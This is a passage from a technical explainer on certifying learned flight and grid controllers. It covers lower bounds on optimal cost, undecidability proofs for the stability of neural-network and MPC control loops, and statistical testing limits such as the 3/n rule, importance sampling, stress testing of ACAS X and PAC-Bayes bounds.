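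Such proofs start from Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let V(x) be the lowest achievable cost from state x. If the controller picks the best command, V(x) equals the cost of the next step plus V at the state that follows. For a nonlinear aircraft, engineers usually cannot solve this equation. They can relax it to an inequality, and look for any function W with

W(x) ≤ cost of the step + W(next state)

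for every state and every allowed command. Now add up these inequalities along a flight. All the W terms cancel except the first and the last, so if W ends at zero, the total cost is at least W(x₀). The commands were arbitrary, so no controller can do better.

For dx/dt = x + u, with the integral of x² + u² as the cost, W = 2x² works. In continuous time, the condition is that x² + u² plus the rate of change of W must never be negative. That sum is

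x² + u² + 4x(x + u) = (u + 2x)² + x²

which is never negative, so every controller that brings x to zero has a cost of at least 2x₀². A gain of 3.35 has a cost of 2.6x₀², which puts it at most 30% above the optimum. The true excess is only 7.7%, because the optimum is 2.414x₀². The designer therefore looks for the largest W that satisfies the inequality, since a low one makes a good controller look worse than it is.

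Summers and Goulart (2013), in *Performance Bounds for Constrained Linear Min-Max Control*, built on earlier work of this kind by Wang and Boyd. They considered linear plants with worst-case disturbances and limits on the controls. To get a lower bound, they dropped the limits and replaced the cost with a lower one for which an exact solution exists. They then adjusted the replacement cost to raise the bound, which went from 3.526 to 6.42 in an example with four states and two controls. For a controller with a cost of 7, this would tighten the guarantee from at most 99% above the optimum to at most 9%. Summers and Goulart left the comparison with actual controllers to later work.

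The calculation also needs the controller's own cost, which simulation can estimate from a sample of flights. *Stability and Performance Verification of Optimization-based Controllers* (Korda and Jones, 2016) computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on that cost for a whole set of starting states. The program tries to write certain expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. The method works only if polynomial equations describe the plant and polynomial equations and inequalities describe the controller. The lower limit applies only to the controller being analyzed, so it does not show how low the best possible controller's cost could be.

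### A certificate for a power grid

The largest of these examples comes from *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (Chertkov, 2026), which calculates lower bounds for models of power grids that have suddenly lost a large load. The larger model has 118 junctions, each with an angle and a frequency, so its state consists of about 236 numbers. Random fluctuations act at every junction, but the controller can act only at the 54 with generators.

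Chertkov gets his bound by making the problem easier. He adds imaginary actuators wherever there is noise. A controller could leave them unused, so they can only lower the optimal cost. If he sets the price of using them correctly, the easier problem has an exact solution:

W = −λ ln(average of exp(−cost/λ))

where λ depends on the noise and the price of control, and the average is over random runs of the grid with no control at all.

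With equally strong noise at every junction, a simple LQR-based controller came within 2.8% of optimal. When the noise varied from place to place, the gap was 39%. Chertkov divides the gap by the controller's own cost, so measured as in the 30% example above, the controller could be up to 64% above the optimum. He then changed the cost function so that it penalized control less at the noisier generators, and the gap fell to 1.2%. The controller's cost hardly changed, while the lower bound rose. But the new cost function defines a different problem, and Chertkov says he cannot tell from his data whether the original 39% came from a poor controller or a loose bound.

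All these percentages are estimates. In the hardest case λ is only 0.000176, so the average depends heavily on rare runs with an unusually low cost. If the simulations miss those runs, they overestimate the lower bound, which makes the controller look better. Chertkov also derived a version that holds with 95% confidence however rare those runs are, but he calls this bound "valid but useless". With 2,048 simulations it is about 0.0006, compared with an estimate of 0.025 and a controller cost of 0.041, so it guarantees only that the controller's cost is no more than about 68 times the optimum.

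The method doesn't transfer directly to aircraft. It assumes that a control has the same effect in every state, but an elevator's effect depends on airspeed. Uncontrolled runs would also be a poor basis for an aircraft as unstable as Austin's hypersonic vehicle. Chertkov steers his simulations towards informative runs, which might help with such an aircraft too, but he tested the method only on grids.

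### Evolving only the weights

Fleming and Purshouse describe a way to use evolution while keeping some of the classical proofs. The genetic algorithm chooses the weights for an established procedure such as LQG, which then calculates the controller. In one of their examples, engineers designed active steering for railway vehicles this way, with a score that balanced ride quality against behaviour in curves. Another example used H-infinity design as the procedure for a magnetically levitated train.

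H-infinity design limits how much the control loop can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. The designer supplies weights, some of which describe how wrong the model may be at each frequency. If the corresponding weighted amplification stays below 1 at every frequency, the loop is stable for every model error within those limits.

Whatever weights the search picks, LQG produces a controller that is stable on the model and optimal for the cost function those weights define, but the designer still has to check the stability margins. H-infinity design adds protection against the stated model errors. It remains unknown whether other weights would have scored better, but stopping the search too early reduces performance without making the controller unstable. The designer should fix the weight that describes model error before the search begins, because otherwise the search can raise the score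 by setting the assumed error close to zero.

In *Multi-Objective Design of Robust Flight Control Systems*, Minisci, Avanzini and colleagues (2008) fixed the weights and evolved the controller itself, which had three gains and controlled the pitching motion of a simplified F-16 model. The score included the weighted amplification. Including it doesn't make every candidate robust, but engineers can calculate the same measure for the final controller, and it covers a whole range of frequencies and model errors, of which test flights cover only a sample.

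Minisci and colleagues compared two designs at three flight conditions, with speeds from 500 to 900 feet per second. One interpolated between separate gains for each condition, and the other used a single set of gains throughout. At each condition, the aircraft had to respond to a command within 1 second, settle within 3 seconds and overshoot by no more than 5%. The single set of gains met all these limits with excellent simulated responses, but its weighted amplification for model error exceeded 1 at every condition, so the guarantee against model error did not hold. Simulated flights of the unaltered model would not have revealed this problem. The researchers could restore the guarantee only by relaxing the limits on the response, especially at the highest speed.

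Engineers can also restrict the search to stable controllers from the start. Fleming and Purshouse cite work by Chen and Cheng, who used an algebraic stability test to identify the stabilizing gains and then searched only those with a genetic algorithm.

### Does the gap matter for safety?

A controller can be optimal, or close to it, and still be unsafe, so the size of the gap matters less than it may seem. The controller in Doyle's counterexample was optimal but had almost no stability margin. In Chertkov's larger grid, the controller that came within 2.8% of optimal still let the angle across some power line pass 90 degrees, his limit for safe operation, in about 29% of runs. His cost function rises smoothly with the angle and adds no special penalty at the limit. He deliberately stressed the grid, so the 29% does not predict how often a real grid would cross the limit. He certifies only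 the cost, not the chance of crossing the limit.

A controller's average cost can limit its chance of crashing if the cost assigned to a crash is high enough. Suppose the cost is never negative and every flight that ends in a crash has a cost of at least 1,000. If the average cost is 2.6, at most 0.26% of flights can end in a crash, because more crashes than that would by themselves push the average above 2.6. The limit is the same whether the best possible average is 2.0 or 2.5. But it requires a reliable figure for the controller's average cost, which is hard to get from a sample of flights when crashes are rare.

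Knowing the gap is more useful for deciding what to work on. If a controller's cost is already close to the lower bound, further training cannot improve it much, and the designer would do better to change the aircraft, perhaps by fitting a faster actuator or a larger elevator. Changing the aircraft is also the better choice when the controls are too weak for any controller to recover, as at a deviation of 1.1 in the version of dx/dt = x + u with a limited u.

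## Why can stability not simply be calculated from the controller's weights?

The designer of a trained controller knows every number in it, which would be enough to determine stability if the controller and the plant were both linear. A single matrix would then carry the state from each time step to the next, and the loop would be stable exactly when every eigenvalue of that matrix was smaller than 1 in magnitude. (Eigenvalues measure how much repeated steps stretch or shrink the state.) A laptop can check this almost instantly. Neural networks have no general test of this kind, even when the plant is linear and the network is small.

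### Many linear pieces

Most theorems on this subject concern networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a linear function of the state plus a constant. The network therefore divides the state space into regions, with a different function in each.

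With two state variables, each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line. Three lines cut a plane into at most 7 regions, and eight lines into at most 37. If all eight lines pass through one point, there are only 16 regions, the number in an eight-unit example in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026).

The number can grow much faster with depth. Take two units that compute

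2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

for x between 0 and 1. The result rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces. Feeding it into a second copy of the same two units gives a curve that rises and falls twice, with four pieces. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and give 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 units in a single layer would give at most 21.

The controller's command changes the state, which feeds back into the same network, so k steps of flight resemble a network k times as deep. If the plant takes the output of those two units as its next state, then after 25 steps, which is one second for Marquis and Farhood's drone, the state is a piecewise linear function of the starting state with 33,554,432 pieces.

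Trained networks often have far fewer regions than they could. Yarbrough and colleagues counted the regions of several benchmark networks within a limited set of inputs. A controller for a simulated lunar lander, with two layers of 64 units, had 734 regions. A 300-unit network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, had 39,835, although 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ possible on-off patterns. A 512-unit controller from an aerospace benchmark had 6,370,164, and the researchers' program listed them all in under 16 minutes. But a complete list of regions doesn't establish whether the loop is stable.

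### Stable pieces, unstable loop

Consider a linear plant with one ReLU unit as its controller:

xₖ₊₁ = −0.4xₖ − 0.9xₖ₋₁ + uₖ, with uₖ = 1.4 ReLU(−xₖ)

When the deviation xₖ is positive, the unit is off and the next deviation is −0.4xₖ − 0.9xₖ₋₁. When xₖ is negative, the unit is on and the next deviation is −1.8xₖ − 0.9xₖ₋₁. Each rule is stable on its own, with the deviation swinging back and forth but shrinking by about 5% a step on average, so an engineer who checked the eigenvalues in both regions would find nothing wrong.

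If the loop starts with x at 1 and then −1, the next values are 0.9, 0.54, −1.03, 1.36, 0.38, −1.38, 2.14, 0.38, −2.08 and 3.39, after which the deviation grows by about 60% every three steps. The trajectory keeps crossing between the regions in an order that makes the deviation grow, although each rule alone would make it shrink.

A loop can also converge when one of its rules alone would diverge. If the next state is −3x for positive x and −0.25x for negative x, the first rule alone would diverge, but the loop goes 1, −3, 0.75, −2.25, 0.56 and so on towards zero, because every two steps multiply the deviation by 0.75.

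So engineers need to know the order in which trajectories visit the regions. They can work this out by hand for two regions, but in general the order can be as complicated as the steps of any computer program.

### No algorithm for every network

A loop is globally asymptotically stable if it returns to the intended condition from every possible state and stays close to it after a small enough disturbance. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) proves that this property is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers, meaning that no algorithm can determine it correctly in every case. Any program that never gives a wrong answer will therefore give no answer for some plants and controllers, however long it runs.

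The best-known undecidable problem is Alan Turing's halting problem: no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians use reduction to prove that other problems are undecidable. They translate every case of a known undecidable problem into a case of the new one, so that an algorithm for the new problem would also solve the old one.

Korda started from saturated linear systems, which have the form

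xₖ₊₁ = sat(Dxₖ)

where D is a matrix and sat leaves numbers between −1 and 1 alone, replaces anything larger with 1 and anything smaller with −1. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, had shown that such a system can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

The trick is to store the tape in the digits of a number. If the symbols ahead of the machine are 3, 5 and 2, the number could be 0.352. To read the first symbol, the system only has to detect that the number lies between 0.3 and 0.4. To move one place along the tape, it multiplies by 10 and subtracts 3, which gives 0.52. Each operation is linear within a range of values, and combinations of sat can join the ranges together. (The actual code leaves gaps between the ranges, so that the joined function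 has no jumps.)

Blondel and colleagues added a flag variable that stays at 1 (or at −1, in a mirror image of the same computation) while the computation continues. If the machine halts, or if the starting numbers never described a valid computation, the flag drops to zero and forces all the other variables to zero. The system therefore returns to zero from every state if and only if the machine halts from every configuration, that is, every combination of tape and internal setting. Hooper had already proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine does that.

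Korda needed only one more step, the identity

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

The identity sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 gives 1.4 − 0 − 1 = 0.4 for x = 0.4, 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 for x = 3, and 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 for x = −2. With n state variables, a network with one hidden layer of 2n units can therefore compute sat(Dx). Half the units compute ReLU(Dx + 1), the other half compute ReLU(Dx − 1), and the output layer subtracts the second set from the first and then subtracts 1. The plant takes the command as its next state, so the closed loop is exactly the saturated system. Since no algorithm can decide stability for every saturated system, none can decide it for every ReLU controller.

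The impossibility is one-sided, because a search can confirm stability whenever a saturated system is stable. Blondel and colleagues first check the eigenvalues of D, which determine how the system behaves close to zero. They then compute where the whole cube of states between −1 and 1 lies after each step. Once the cube has shrunk strictly inside its original boundary, nothing saturates any more and the linear rule brings every state to zero. For a stable system, this happens after a finite number of steps. For an unstable one the search never ends, and there is no formula for how many steps to try before concluding that the system is unstable. An engineer can't always prove instability by finding a repeating oscillation either, because some unstable saturated systems have none.

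The same limit applies to Lyapunov functions. A program can search for one among larger and larger formulas, but Korda's theorem shows that no general method can calculate how large the formulas must get before a failed search proves the loop unstable.

### Safety is undecidable too

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proved that no single algorithm can decide, for every loop with a ReLU controller, whether the loop can ever enter a forbidden state. This holds even if the plant only passes the network's output back as its next input.

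Schilling and Zimmermann used a counter machine, which has two counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. This machine can carry out any computation, so its halting problem is undecidable. Its state consists of three numbers, the current line number and the values of the two counters. They built a network that takes in these three numbers and outputs their values after the next instruction.

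The network must recognise which line the machine has reached. If p is the current line, one way to detect line 7 is

ReLU(p − 6) − 2 ReLU(p − 7) + ReLU(p − 8)

which is 1 when p = 7 and 0 for every other whole number. The network uses signals like this to switch on the right instruction. If the forbidden state is "the machine has reached its last line", the loop enters it exactly when the machine halts.

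Networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights are enough for this, even when the loop starts from a single known state. One wide hidden layer is also enough if the network has more inputs and outputs. The layers have to get wider as the counter machine's program gets longer, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks of one fixed size.

Simulating the loop from a known starting state will eventually reveal any danger, but if the loop is safe, the simulation will run forever without proving it.

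### Limited questions are decidable but hard

The counter machine needs unlimited time and counters that can grow without limit. The saturated systems keep their variables between −1 and 1 but need unlimited digits. Real flights end, and flight computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. With these limits, the questions become decidable in principle, since a program could try every case. But even three 32-bit numbers have about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, too many to try one by one.

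*Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) relaxes the definition of stability to allow for small numerical errors, up to a chosen tolerance. Under this definition, the problem is generally decidable if the state and the time have limits, but it remains undecidable without those limits.

Even if we ignore feedback, it can be hard to determine whether any input in a given range makes the network output a forbidden command. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Sälzer and Lange later fixed some problems in the proof, as Schilling and Zimmermann recount. This means that it is quick to check whether a given input produces the forbidden command, but every known method of finding such an input can take exponentially long in the worst case.

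The difficulty comes from the fact that ReLU units can do logic. If a, b and c are each 1 for true or 0 for false, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such conditions, so finding an input that produces a certain output can amount to solving a large logic puzzle. If someone supplies the pattern of on and off units, the rest is an easy linear problem, but the number of possible patterns doubles with every unit. Network solvers, the programs that answer such questions, try to rule out most of the patterns without examining them one by one.

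These theorems assume that engineers know the weights exactly. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking a network becomes harder if they know the weights only within tolerances, however tight. Even purely linear networks, which are otherwise easy to check, then become hard to check.

A Lyapunov function can also be a ReLU network, and Yarbrough and colleagues proved in November 2026 that checking whether such a function is positive and checking whether it falls are both co-NP-complete. A failure can be demonstrated quickly with a single state that violates either condition, but confirming that no such state exists may take exponentially long.

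A program that already has the corners of every region can easily check that the function is positive, because a linear function is lowest at a corner. Finding the regions is hard, and even counting them is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Checking that the function falls can be hard even within a single region, because the plant's equations may be nonlinear.

### Is learning to blame?

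Engineers cannot avoid the problem in these theorems simply by deriving a controller from equations instead of training a neural network. A linear rule with limits on its commands is enough to cause it. Suppose the plant takes the command as its next state, and the controller commands Dx, with each command limited to between −1 and 1. The loop is again sat(Dx), although nothing in it was trained.

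Model predictive control (MPC) is well established and also needs no training. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective function over a short horizon, subject to limits on the states and commands. It applies the first command, measures the new state and plans again. Löfberg (2026) proved in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* that no algorithm can determine, for every such controller, whether it is stable, even if the plant is linear and the controller looks only one step ahead.

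One of his constructions is short enough to give for a single state variable. The plant is xₖ₊₁ = 2axₖ + uₖ, and the next state, z, must lie between −1 and 1. The controller minimises u² + z². Since u = z − 2ax, the cost is

(z − 2ax)² + z² = 2(z − ax)² + 2(ax)²

The last term doesn't depend on z, so the controller picks the allowed z closest to ax, which is sat(ax). Replacing a with a matrix gives every saturated linear system. Löfberg showed with another construction that three state variables and six commands are enough, although the number of limits can then grow.

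Stability can be undecidable even for equations of motion that include no controller. In 1976, the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide stability from the coefficients of polynomial equations. Korda (2026) proved in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that no algorithm can decide stability in the weaker sense, which requires only that trajectories starting close enough stay close. The problem is already undecidable with five state variables. A month later, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) proved the corresponding result for global asymptotic stability in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*. They used polynomials whose terms all have the same odd degree, which can be as low as three.

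Learning therefore does not cause the undecidability, but it makes stability harder to prove in practice. Training usually rewards good flying rather than ease of proof, and it can leave the engineer with thousands of weights and no obvious Lyapunov function.

### One controller at a time

An undecidability theorem rules out a method that works for every controller, but a particular controller may still have a short proof of stability. Some whole classes are also easy to check. Blondel and colleagues showed that the eigenvalue test decides stability for saturated systems whose matrix D is symmetric, and Löfberg points out that the same kind of test works for linear MPC without limits on the states and commands. Any general method must sometimes fail to finish or return an inconclusive result, but it can still prove many useful controllers stable.

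Faster computers and better AI can help engineers prove more controllers stable, but they can't make an undecidable problem decidable. AI has also helped establish the limits. Shevchenko and colleagues report that Korda obtained his 2026 proof with AI systems, and Löfberg used an OpenAI model to improve his constructions. Unlike undecidability, NP-completeness doesn't rule out an algorithm, and a better one could make many large networks practical to check.

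Engineers usually avoid the general problem by choosing a design with a stability proof. In MPC, they can require every plan to end in a region where a simple controller, already proved stable, would respect all the limits. They then add a final cost equal to what that controller would incur from there on. After one step, the rest of the old plan followed by one step of the simple controller is still a valid plan, and its cost is the old plan's cost minus that of the step already taken. The best new plan costs no more than this, so the cost of the best plan falls at every step and serves as a Lyapunov function.

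The same approach can work for a neural network. Suppose the plant is xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + uₖ, and the software limits the network's command to at most 0.4 times the size of xₖ. Then the deviation shrinks by at least 10% at every step, whatever the weights are, so nobody has to count regions or look inside the network to prove stability. However, the limit excludes some good controllers, including u = −0.5x, which would remove the whole deviation in a single step.

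## How much testing would replace a proof?

When nobody can prove that a controller is safe, engineers fly it many times, in simulation or in the air, and count the failures. From that count they calculate an upper limit on how often it fails. The calculation doesn't use the controller's weights or the equations describing the aircraft, so it works equally well for a neural network, an evolved formula or an LQR loop. The limit applies only to what the engineers count as a failure, which might be a crash if they are testing safety, or a path error above 30 metres if they are testing performance.

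### Three divided by n

Suppose each flight fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n flights in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. After n flights without a failure, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. The "95%" means that if p were higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in 20. Marquis and Farhood's simplest policy kept the drone stable in all 1,000 test episodes with familiar faults, so the probability of instability in such an episode is below 0.3%.

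After T hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/T per hour. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing that a controller meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. The world's jets together fly more than 75 million hours a year, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). If they all carried the same controller, the test would take about 40 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and if engineers then changed the controller to fix the fault, the count would strictly have to start again.

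*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that makes such a strict target look reasonable. A system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

The trials also have to be independent. A thousand flights on one calm afternoon all meet similar wind, so as a test of how the controller handles gusts, they are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

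### Does software escape the arithmetic?

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that software needs no less testing than a hinge or a pump, even though it doesn't wear out. A faulty program fails when an input triggers the fault, and inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures look random. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second. To have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it can fail on only about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

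Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers fix the faults that testing reveals. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

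The second shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and let the aircraft follow the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can't rule out this kind of dependence at the level aviation needs. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Neural networks trained separately on one simulator would have a similar problem, because they would all learn from the same simulator errors.

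### Prior evidence and backups

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, so it seems unfair to ignore what they already know. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much prior evidence can help. An observer with no idea of the failure rate, who has seen t₀ hours without a failure, should put the probability of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without prior evidence, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of surviving a ten-hour flight is 99%. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion clean hours first. In the simplest case, prior evidence acts like b extra hours of clean testing, and the formula becomes (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). If t₀ is 1,000 hours and t is a billion, practically all the confidence has to come from b.

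A good record with similar products is one possible source. If a development method has met its reliability target n times out of n, the same reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will do so again. After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, even assuming that it resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

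Their more promising suggestion is to design the rest of the system so that no single program has to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, the best failure rate anyone could claim for safety software was one in 10,000 demands, and 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support that figure. If a learned controller gets into trouble once in 100,000 hours, and a simple backup fails to rescue the aircraft once in 10,000 attempts, together they would have one catastrophe in a billion hours. Testing the two parts would take 300,000 flight hours and 30,000 rescues, which is expensive but possible.

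The backup's failure rate has to hold for the kinds of emergency the controller actually causes. If the controller causes one every 100,000 hours, collecting 30,000 real ones would again take three billion hours. Engineers must therefore create artificial emergencies and argue that they resemble the real ones, or prove something about the backup.

### Three billion hours in a simulator

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument and noted that cheap, fast computers had made very long tests feasible. They added that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, although others often said they had. If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time, 10,000 copies can fly three billion hours in under two weeks.

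A million simulated runs without a failure limit the failure probability to about 3 in a million, but only for the simulated aircraft in the simulated weather, with each condition occurring as often as the engineer chose. Suppose the simulator is perfect except for one kind of icing. Real aircraft meet this icing once in 100,000 hours, and it makes the controller fail one time in 100. The true failure rate is then at least one in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target, and more runs would not reveal it. If the X-43A's engineers had run their flawed model a billion times, they would presumably have seen many successful flights. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that even intensive, expensive analyses supporting such tiny accident probabilities are "so often wrong".

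The estimate can also be wrong when the simulator is accurate but the aircraft's use changes. Imagine a controller that crashes only in strong gusts, on one in 10,000 flights that meet them. If 1% of test flights have strong gusts, its failure probability in testing is one in a million per flight. An operator in the mountains who meets such gusts on 30% of flights will see a rate 30 times higher with the same software.

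Real flights can help by checking the simulator. According to Katz and colleagues, the team developing ACAS Xa, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters between aircraft. Even if these had been random trials, 279 successes would only have put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure probability. They weren't random, because the pilots had to keep a safe distance throughout. The flights showed where the simulation tools needed correcting, and the developers then used those tools to simulate encounters in large numbers. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations revealed further changes to make.

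### Importance sampling

Most simulated flights are uneventful, so the engineer learns little from most of the computing time. Measuring a small probability takes even more flights than showing that it is below some limit. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives 10^(r+2) as the number of ordinary samples needed to measure a probability of 10⁻ʳ to within about 10%, which is 100 billion samples for a probability of one in a billion.

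*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* lists importance sampling as one remedy. This method simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose strong gusts occur on one flight in 10,000, and the controller crashes on 1% of those flights and no others. Its true crash probability is one in a million, so 100,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no crashes. If the engineer puts strong gusts in half the runs, about 500 of the 100,000 will end in a crash. Strong gusts are now 5,000 times too common, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated crash probability is 500 / 5,000 / 100,000, or one in a million.

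This works well if the engineer or algorithm choosing the conditions can identify those likely to cause failure. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) tested four variants on a simulated F-16 with an automatic system that pulls it out of dives. They defined failure as reaching certain regions of unusually high pitch or low altitude, not necessarily crashing. The failure probability, estimated from ten million ordinary runs, was 0.43%. Two variants gave estimates about 61% too low, and the other two found almost no failures. The better two gave nearly the same estimate in each of 20 repetitions, so repeating them did not reveal the error. Each used at least 300,000 samples, and that many ordinary runs would typically have given an estimate within about 3% of the true probability.

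*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds even if the algorithm concentrates its runs in the wrong conditions. The method always draws a fixed share of the runs from ordinary conditions, which prevents any single failure from counting too heavily. On a car-braking problem, its limit approached the true failure probability faster than the standard limit did. But the guarantee includes a safety term that shrinks only as 1/n, where n is the number of runs. At 95% confidence, with half the runs drawn from ordinary conditions, that term alone is about 17/n. Certifying a failure probability of one in a billion would therefore take about 17 billion runs, more than the three billion that suffice when ordinary runs produce no failures.

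### Stress-testing ACAS X

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely ways a system can fail, instead of estimating the probability of failure. It uses reinforcement learning to control the disturbances rather than the aircraft. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xa, in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The system advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Its designers computed the advice by optimising over a probabilistic model of encounters and stored it in a large table.

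In the simulator, two aircraft carried the same prototype and had perfect sensors. The pilots obeyed a first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. The learner controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. It earned a large reward for a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise, it lost more points the farther apart the aircraft passed. It always lost points for improbable manoeuvres.

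Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with up to 2,000 iterations for each, and found near collisions in 18. They also found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on the two-aircraft problem, ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time as their search.

These percentages are not failure probabilities, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the learner then looked for the worst plausible flying. In some cases, a pilot flew aggressively against the advice before obeying it. Other cases exposed a real weakness in which three aircraft could receive conflicting coordination messages, then all follow the same climb rate and stay at the same height as one another. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

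The researchers also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. A search from 2,700 starting positions found 28 such encounters, and a search for encounters in which only TCAS failed found 39. ACAS X also did better in a random simulation of 75 million encounters, where the probability of a near collision was 17% lower than with TCAS.

The search found no near collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm missed it. Stress testing is a good way to find faults, but a failed search gives no number to replace 3/n.

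### Can training flights count as tests?

All the limits so far assume that the controller was finished before the test began. If an engineer trains 1,000 candidates that each crash on 5% of flights, and tries each one on 100 flights, about six will get through without a crash by luck. Applying the 3/n rule to one of those six would put its crash probability below 3%, when it is actually 5%.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The correction multiplies 20 by the number of candidates before taking the logarithm. For 1,000 candidates and 100 flights, the limit becomes 9.9%. This is a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a controller can do on new flights than on the ones used to choose it.

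For neural networks, the number of candidates is enormous. If each of the 7,044 parameters in Marquis and Farhood's policy is stored in 32 bits, there are 2^225,408 possible networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 156,000. After 1,000 clean training flights, the bound on the crash probability would be 156, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 16 million clean flights.

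The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bound extends this idea to infinite families of controllers. It replaces the logarithm with the VC dimension, the largest number of test cases for which every combination of passes and failures is produced by some controller in the family. For ReLU networks this dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so the same difficulty arises for large networks. The bound has to cover every network that training could have produced, including ones that merely memorised the training flights.

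PAC-Bayes bounds are often tighter because they depend on where training actually ended up. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before training, the engineer fixes a probability distribution over controllers, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution, and the aircraft draws its controller from that one. With 95% confidence, the average failure rate in new environments is at most

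training failure rate + √((KL + ln(40√n)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training environments and KL measures how far training has moved the distribution away from the prior. With 1,000 environments and a KL of 20, the added term is 12 percentage points, so a 4% crash rate in training guarantees at most 16% in new environments. With a KL of 5,000, the added term is 1.6 and the bound is vacuous again. Large networks often move that far unless training deliberately holds them back.

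Anirudha Majumdar, Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar developed a method that trains a controller by minimising the bound itself. They tested it on a Parrot Swing, a small commercial drone, flying through obstacle courses it had not seen before. Such guarantees can be useful for a light drone that can tolerate some collisions, but the limits are a few per cent or more and apply only to new courses drawn from the same distribution as the training ones.

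The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing autonomous flight software, studied what such guarantees require in an aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that the inputs in flight must fit the distribution identified during development, so they examine monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. They also warn that evaluating several models on the same test data invalidates the guarantee unless developers control this carefully. The network's performance may also differ from what the developers measured once it runs on the aircraft's own computer.

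### A proposed certificate for black boxes

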